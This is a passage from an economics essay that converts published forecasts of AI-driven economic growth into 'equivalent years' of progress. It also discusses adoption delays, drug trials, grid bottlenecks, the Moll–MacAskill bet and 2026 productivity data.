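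Rapid replacement also makes equipment more expensive to own. An airline that expects to use a plane for 25 years has to recover about 4 percent of its price each year. If something better made the plane worthless after two and a half years, the airline would have to recover 40 percent a year. But old equipment would soon matter less. If the total stock of equipment grew by 30 percent a year, equipment from before the boom would make up at most 7 percent of it after a decade, even if nobody scrapped any.

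Jones also expects political resistance, because people who own planes or are trained to fly them will try to block a replacement that would make their assets and skills worthless. Governments already struggle with such demands for protection at ordinary growth rates.

Davidson replied that AI could raise output a lot before anyone had to rebuild much infrastructure. An AI as capable as the best people could learn medicine, law, teaching or business consulting from material on the internet, and a company could then run as many copies as it had customers for. The AI could also guide plumbers or factory workers through their jobs in real time. Where the law required a qualified person, AI might do most of the work and have that person approve it.

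Jones thought doctors and lawyers would oppose this too, and that governments, whose workers often belong to strong unions, were unlikely to replace those workers quickly. A legal requirement for human approval would also create a bottleneck. If a lawyer could check the AI's work in a tenth of the time it would take to do it, the lawyer could handle at most ten times as many cases, however many copies of the AI were available.

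Davidson agreed that politics could delay explosive growth significantly, but didn't think politics could prevent it permanently. If one region let AI and robots automate its economy, that economy would grow explosively. Other regions would then copy it, or the region would eventually produce most of the world's output.

This is a good answer to the claim that resistance would stop explosive growth forever, but the delay could be long. Suppose that the first region produces 5 percent of world output and grows by 30 percent a year while everywhere else grows by 3 percent. In the tenth year, world output grows by only 11 percent, and the decade contains 23 equivalent years instead of the 89 it would contain if the whole world grew by 30 percent a year. The region takes almost 13 years to reach half of world output. The delay would be shorter if other regions copied it early.

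### How long adoption takes

Comin and Hobijn (2010) found in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended this research to 31 technologies and 139 countries in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* and found an average of 41 years. Their estimates are uncertain, and they kept only the 57 percent that were plausible and reasonably precise.

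| Technology | Average years from invention to adoption |
|---|---|
| Solar power | 56 |
| Electricity | 49 |
| Cars | 39 |
| Electric cars | 37 |
| Wind power | 23 |
| Mobile phones | 14 |
| Internet | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2 |

These figures measure how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, and widespread use takes longer. The figures also depend on what counts as the invention. Fink and colleagues date electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype. They also date mobile phones from 1973, ten years before the commercial release that Davidson used. Starting Davidson's example in 1973 lengthens it from 38 years to 48. At 8.9 times the speed, it lengthens from 4.3 years to 5.4.

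Adoption has sped up slowly. On average, a technology invented a century later than another reached countries in about a third of the time. If that trend continued, adoption would become ten times as fast in two centuries. For technologies invented since 1990, the delay before adoption has shrunk about five times as quickly, but that estimate is based only on three generations of mobile networks.

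Technologies spread fastest when people already have the equipment they need. According to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, ChatGPT had users in almost every country within days of its release because the internet was already there. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) says 40 percent of American employees use AI at work, up from 20 percent two years earlier. The internet took around five years to reach the level of adoption that AI reached in two, so AI spread only about two and a half times as fast, even though its users already had internet connections.

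This evidence supports Davidson on services delivered by software and Jones on almost everything else. Genetically modified crops still take an average of 16.5 years to get from discovery to regulatory approval, partly because breeders have to adapt them to local soil, climate and pests. At ten times the speed, that would take 20 months, which is enough time for one or two harvests of an annual crop. Clean energy technologies typically take decades to reach even 1 percent of their market.

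Policy can shorten some delays. Genetically modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80 percent of cotton land in the United States but only five in South Africa. WIPO attributes South Africa's faster adoption partly to simpler approval. This fits Davidson's expectation that places with looser rules will move first, though the difference is twofold rather than tenfold.

### Why adoption can matter more than research

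*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) assumes that the world takes an average of 54 years to benefit from a scientific advance. The advances people start using in a given decade would therefore come mostly from research done decades earlier, and faster research would take just as long, on average, to affect daily life unless adoption sped up too.

Suppose people begin the decade using science that is 54 years old. The table shows how many years' worth of progress reaches them by the end of the decade.

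| | Research at the usual speed | Research ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Delay stays at 54 years | 10 | 10 |
| Delay falls to 5.4 years | 59 | 100 |

When research and adoption both speed up tenfold for a decade, people get a full century's worth of progress. Fifty-four years' worth comes from putting to use discoveries made before the decade began. Faster adoption alone brings 59 years' worth, while faster research alone brings only the usual ten.

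The 54-year average hides large differences between fields, and AI software reaches users far sooner. The average also includes countries far behind the frontier, so part of the gain from faster adoption is catch-up growth. In a frontier economy, research would matter more.

### A drug trial and a queue for electricity

In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Phase 3 is the large test that normally comes before approval. Insilico discovered the drug with the help of generative AI. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says the company needs 9 to 18 months to get from nothing to a drug candidate. "But after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic," he said, as quoted in Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial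 for AI-Developed Drug* (2026).

The trial will give 320 patients the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. According to Insilico Medicine's announcement, the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Even if Insilico recruited every patient on the first day and got approval the day after treatment ended, the process would take a year, so it could go at most three or four times as fast.

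Most of the time so far has been spent on things other than treatment. In an earlier trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Recruitment began in April 2023 and the last patient's final visit was in August 2024, according to Springer Nature Communities' *Preliminary Phase 2a readout for a novel drug*, so the trial took about 70 weeks. If everything except the treatment had gone ten times as fast, the trial would have taken 18 weeks, making it about four times as fast overall. Another two years passed before the first Phase 3 patient received a dose.

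Companies can run many trials at once, so a boom could still produce many new drugs. But if each drug had to build on what doctors learned from the previous one, and each trial took a year, companies could run at most ten trials in a row in a decade.

Many data centres face a different delay: waiting for a connection to the electricity grid. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) describes rapid growth despite tightening bottlenecks. In November 2026 the agency projected that data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The agency says slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging are holding data centres back. Planned projects in Texas,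 Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support.

Doubling in about five years means that the industry that would have to grow first grows by about 15 percent a year, half the rate of an explosive economy. Computing can grow faster than electricity use because chips keep becoming more efficient. A wait for a grid connection has no biological minimum, unlike a year of treatment, and companies could shorten it by building their own power stations. They would still need turbines and transformers, which manufacturers can't supply ten times as fast without building more factories.

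### What the arithmetic supports

If world output grew by 30 percent a year for a decade, the 89 equivalent years would already include the adoption of new technology, because output counts only what people produce. Slow trials and grid queues are reasons to doubt that growth would reach 30 percent, but they wouldn't reduce the number of equivalent years if it did.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim is about technological progress, which they define broadly to include scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances. A century's worth of those advances could happen in ten years while hospitals, houses and power grids changed much less, so their claim could be true even if Davidson's was false.

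Neither claim gives a date for any particular event. The speed-up is an average across fields, so inventions would arrive in a different order than in a uniformly compressed century. Davidson's 7 years for electrification fairly represents the average pace, but a technology that needs as much construction could take far longer. The 31-hour missile crisis is purely an illustration, because growth rates don't measure how quickly leaders make decisions.

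To estimate the date of an event, one has to list the steps leading to it and divide each step's duration by its own speed-up. If half of electrification's 70 years had been construction that could go only twice as fast, and everything else had gone ten times as fast, electrification would have taken 21 years.

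## Put published growth forecasts on one scale

Forecasts of growth with advanced AI range from about 2 percent a year to 100 percent. At a 2 percent baseline, a decade at those rates would contain anywhere from 10 to 350 equivalent years. But people who quote the same percentage may mean different things by it, so a reader should answer six questions before converting a forecast:

1. What is growing? Total output includes population growth, and a forecast of total factor productivity (TFP) needs a TFP baseline.
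2. Which country? The 2 percent baseline describes the United States, so it doesn't suit a forecast for China or the world.
3. Are the figures real or nominal? Only real growth can be compared with the 2 percent baseline.
4. Does the rate last? One year at 15 percent is worth 7 equivalent years, and a decade at 15 percent is worth 71.
5. When does it start? A forecast of fast growth in the 2030s is compatible with slow growth until then.
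6. What does it depend on? A forecast of growth if AI takes over half of office work doesn't say how likely that is.

Most of the forecasts below are for total American output, whereas 2 percent is the long-run growth rate of output per person. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) assume that the labour force grows by only 0.33 percent a year. The mismatch is therefore small at present, since ignoring this growth adds less than two equivalent years to a decade.

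### The range of forecasts in 2026

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) answer "Probably not". They consider growth above 10 percent in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, though they say they aren't making a forecast. A decade at that rate contains 20 to 25 equivalent years.

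The predictions they argue against are much higher. Dario Amodei's forecast of 10 to 15 percent annual growth gives 48 to 71 equivalent years in a decade, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's 30 percent gives 132 if it lasts the whole decade. Sholto Douglas's advice to allow for "economic doublings" in the 2030s is harder to convert. Moll and Imas take it to mean a doubling every year, which gives 350 equivalent years. If the economy doubled only twice in the 2030s, growth would average 15 percent and the decade would contain 70.

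Elon Musk endorsed Douglas's post but expects far less growth in the near term. On September 18 he guessed that AI would raise US growth from about 2 percent to about 4 percent in 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026). Twelve days later he guessed "more than 3.3 percent", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026) reports. These forecasts don't contradict his endorsement, because they concern different years. But if growth stayed at 4 percent for the first four years of a decade and output doubled every year after that, the decade would contain 218 equivalent years instead of 350.

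Tom Cunningham's compendium of forecasts separates "AI Insiders" from "Economists and Institutionalists", two groups that have disagreed for years. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that they may disagree because of their starting beliefs, not their beliefs about AI. The prominent insiders may also be unrepresentative. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, successful forecasters and the public about growth in 2030, the median answer in every group was 2.5 percent, or 12 equivalent years in a decade.

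The institute also found that about 80 percent of each group it asked expected little visible change in the world by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). This finding can't go on the scale, because output could grow a lot while daily life stayed familiar.

Several other forecasts fall in between:

- The Dallas Fed's scenarios, as Moneywise describes them, have output per person growing by 1.9 percent a year without AI and 2.1 percent with a modest boost, a difference of one equivalent year per decade. The Dallas Fed also drew two "singularity" paths, one up and one down.
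- The economist Gad Levanon expects growth of 3 to 4 percent through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).
- Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer long-term growth of about 7 percent a year from what companies are investing in AI. This is an average over very different outcomes. Their scenarios for 2030 alone range from 5 to 58 percentage points of extra cumulative growth.

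Korinek and colleagues give three scenarios instead of a forecast. In the year to the start of 2030, growth is 2.4 percent if AI brings modest change, 5.4 percent if the change is substantial and 15.4 percent if it is extreme. These are continuous rates, so 15.4 percent corresponds to 16.6 percent with annual compounding.

| Forecast or scenario | Growth per year | Equivalent years in a decade |
|---|---|---|
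| Dallas Fed, modest AI boost | 2.1% | 10 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2.4% (continuous) | 12 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median | 2.5% | 12 |
| Levanon | 3–4% | 15–20 |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | 4–5% | 20–25 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 5.4% (continuous) | 27 |
| Wachter and Wachter, long-term average | 7% | 34 |
| Amodei | 10–15% | 48–71 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 15.4% (continuous) | 78 |
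| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 132 |
| Douglas, doubling every year | 100% | 350 |

The last column shows what each rate would produce if it lasted ten years, though few of these forecasters predict that it will. Levanon's forecast ends in 2031. Korinek and colleagues stop in 2030, mainly because their model leaves out robots.

### Jack Clark's $44 trillion

In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the annual meeting of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030. Reuters' *Anthropic's Clark says AI's impact accelerating quickly* (2026) attributed the forecast to an internal company model. The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) gave the starting level as $30 trillion, which makes the increase 47 percent, or 19 equivalent years. The same article called the increase nearly a doubling, but a doubling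 would be 35 equivalent years.

Converting a level of GDP requires a starting level, a price basis and two dates. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the exact figure for GDP in 2030 as $44.4 trillion at 2025 prices, so it is adjusted for inflation. In the accompanying paper, "2030" means the start of the year, and output is then 40 percent higher than in mid-2026, which implies a starting level of $31.7 trillion. Output therefore grows by an average of 10 percent a year for three and a half years, which contain 17 equivalent years.

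Misreading any of these details changes the answer. If the $44.4 trillion were nominal and prices rose by 3 percent a year, real output would rise by only 26 percent, or 12 equivalent years. If "by 2030" meant the end of the year, growth would average 7.8 percent a year.

The figure comes from the extreme scenario, in which AI affects 30 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030, compared with about 1.4 percent in mid-2026. GDP reaches $36.3 trillion in the substantial scenario and $34.1 trillion in the modest one, and it would be about $33.5 trillion without AI. Korinek and colleagues write that the scenarios aren't predictions and attach no probabilities to them, so "forecast" was the wrong word. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

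Clark called the figure "very outlandish" but said continued progress in AI implied it. In an earlier interview on Conversations with Tyler, *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, he predicted growth of 3 to 5 percent, which gives 15 to 25 equivalent years in a decade.

The model behind the figure doesn't really support Clark's further argument that so much growth would require new industries and inventions. In the last year of the extreme scenario, output grows 7.7 times as fast as it would without AI, and measured TFP grows 7.3 times as fast. But the model's stock of ideas grows by 2.02 percent instead of 1.67 percent, which is only about 1.2 years' worth of new ideas. Almost all of the extra growth comes from AI doing existing tasks and from a capital stock 56 percent larger than it would otherwise be. AI is itself a major invention, but the model counts its effects as automation.

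Ideas contribute so little because physical tasks hold research back. Korinek and colleagues think they have probably underestimated the contribution because their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. More than one reviewer made the same criticism.

### The bet on a 15 percent year

In August 2026 Moll also bet against very fast growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. They staked $60,000 in total, and Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against them. At these four-to-one odds, the bet favours MacAskill's side if the chance of such a year is above 20 percent.

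The rise has to be in real output per person. If official statistics ever include AI systems in the population, the bettors will still divide by the number of humans. They measure the rise from the highest quarter recorded up to a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. If output fell 10 percent from its peak and then rose 20 percent in a year, it would be only 8 percent above the old peak.

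A year at 15 percent is worth 7.1 equivalent years, but entering the bet on the scale as 71 years per decade would be a mistake, because MacAskill's side needs only one such year to win. If growth were 2 percent a year for six years and 15 percent in the seventh, MacAskill's side would win, although the seven years would contain only 13 equivalent years. If growth were 14 percent in all seven years, MacAskill's side would lose, although output per person would have grown to two and a half times its starting level and the period would contain 46 equivalent years.

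The bet is therefore a good test of whether growth will spike, but it doesn't reliably show how much will change by 2033. The extreme scenario would settle the bet early, because output per person would rise by about 16 percent in the year to the start of 2030 if the population grew as slowly as the model's labour force.

Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) called the disagreement genuine and important and sided with Moll. By November more people had apparently joined in. EconoTimes, summarising a roundup by the economist Arnold Kling, listed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson on Moll's, and gave Moll's possible loss as $80,000 instead of the original $40,000.

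### Reasons to doubt double-digit growth

Moll and Imas advise people to start with the income level they expect. Making Americans twice as rich in 15 years would take average growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Average growth of 16.6 percent would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Since growth starts at about 2 percent, it would have to end well above these averages. If it rose steadily, the final rate would be about 7.5 percent for a doubling in 15 years and about 33 percent for a tenfold rise.

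This helps show what a percentage implies, but it isn't evidence about AI, because people in 1800 would presumably have given low answers if asked about 1900.

The main argument is about what has to go right. Moll and Imas agree that AI's abilities are growing explosively, and that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits. A textbook model produces explosive growth if machines can replace workers, because labour then stops being a bottleneck. In their view, though, such models depend on five assumptions that all have to hold in practice:

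- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending a lot on whatever AI automates.
- Companies invest enough to produce the extra output, and somebody buys it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, so technology advances explosively.

The five assumptions aren't independent, since AI that could automate most office work could probably also do a lot of research. If they were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of holding, all five would hold only 17 percent of the time. An assumption can also fail partially, which might reduce growth from 30 percent to 12 percent, still in double digits.

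A short boom doesn't require the assumption about research. The extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth even though its stock of ideas grows hardly any faster than usual, and Moll and Imas's own textbook example works by replacing labour with capital. Faster research would matter much more over several decades.

Automation doesn't have to cover the whole economy either. In a model by Epoch AI, growth may exceed 20 percent once AI has automated 30 percent of useful tasks, but exceeding 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of them. Speed is a bigger problem for the extreme scenario, in which AI's share of tasks rises about twentyfold in three and a half years. Past technologies usually took decades to spread.

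The assumption about spending is probably the most doubtful of the five, because it requires AI to avoid Baumol's effect. Davidson replies that AI would keep moving into new tasks, but that depends on robots as well as software.

Finding buyers for the extra output is also a problem. In the extreme scenario, workers' total income is almost the same as it would be without AI, and all of the extra income goes to owners of capital. They would have to spend or invest that income for the extra output to be sold. The scenario can't show whether they would, because the model leaves out shortfalls in demand.

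In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules out explosive growth. Moll and Imas could accept that conclusion, because they claim only that double-digit growth is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and decline to argue about 2080 or 2100.

Even if growth reached double digits, it might not stay there. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use the light bulb as an example of an invention that raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it. Once everybody had light bulbs, output per hour stayed higher, but its growth rate fell back. If AI worked like that, each year at 15 percent would count as 7 equivalent years, but growth would return to normal after a few such years.

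### An estimate from 2024

In May 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise TFP by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on those tasks (Liang Jie 2026, *谁想体验一把集体失业？*, a Chinese essay on AI and growth). American TFP normally grows by 1 to 1.5 percent a year, so a gain of 0.66 percent equals about half a year of normal progress, and the decade would contain about 10.5 years' worth.

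In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) replied by comparing AI to past technological revolutions, which suggested that it would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Over a decade, that adds up to at least 12 times Acemoglu's total.

Acemoglu's method is sound for a known list of tasks and savings, but the list soon went out of date. He has since said that AI agents came sooner than he expected. The nearest current equivalent to his forecast is the modest scenario, in which GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than without AI. Korinek and colleagues describe this as ten extra months of ordinary growth.

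### Growth and productivity in 2026

American growth hasn't sped up yet. It averaged 2.4 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the end of 2024 and was 2.2 percent over 2025, according to Bivens in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* 24/7 Wall St. reports an annual rate of 2.2 percent again for the second quarter of 2026. A decade at 2.2 percent would contain 11 equivalent years.

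AI already contributes to these figures through spending on data centres, which raises GDP whether or not anyone later does useful work with them. EconoTimes cites an estimate that AI-related investment added 1.39 percentage points to US growth in the four quarters to September 2026. That would be more than half of all growth, but such estimates can exaggerate AI's contribution if they don't subtract imported chips. Bivens disputes the popular claim that AI spending alone kept the United States out of recession in 2025.

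Productivity is the better measure of AI's usefulness. American output per hour grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown by an average of 1.6 percent a year since, according to ITIF (2025), a technology think tank. Growth has picked up in recent years, but *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a 2026 Federal Reserve staff paper, attributes the pickup mostly to causes that predate generative AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues find in the paper that AI's effect on productivity is small so far and that most companies use AI lightly or not at all, but they think large and lasting effects are likely.

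Bank of America estimates the effect so far at 0.1 percent (Fortune, 2026), which is about 18 days of ordinary growth. The bank expects the eventual productivity boom to be up to ten times larger.

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that the American AI industry's output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. One year of growth at that rate equals over 150 years at a 2 percent baseline. This output is hard to see in national accounts because they spread it across many industries. Spending on AI computing grew much more slowly, by over 140 percent a year, because each dollar bought far more.

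GDP may also miss some of AI's benefits. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that companies often record the cost of training models as a current expense instead of an investment. GDP can therefore understate AI's wider effect on productivity, even though it overstates the immediate effect by counting data centre spending.

Delays may also explain the weak figures. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said in September that companies first have to pay for reorganising their data and their work, according to Zhao Ying (2026), in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*. McCrory estimated that today's models, as people use them now, could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Adding that to the Congressional Budget Office's long-run growth forecast of 1.7 percent would give 3.5 percent, or 17 equivalent years in a decade.

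The data show that explosive growth hasn't begun. It is too early to tell which of Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios is closest, because they all start from the same position in mid-2026 and barely differ before 2028. The modest scenario might be hard to recognise even in 2030, when its growth is only 0.4 percentage points above the rate without AI. Statisticians revised growth in the second quarter of 2026 by more than that, from 1.5 to 2.2 percent. The substantial scenario would be much easier to recognise, since its growth of 5.4 percent is faster than in any year of the dot-com boom.
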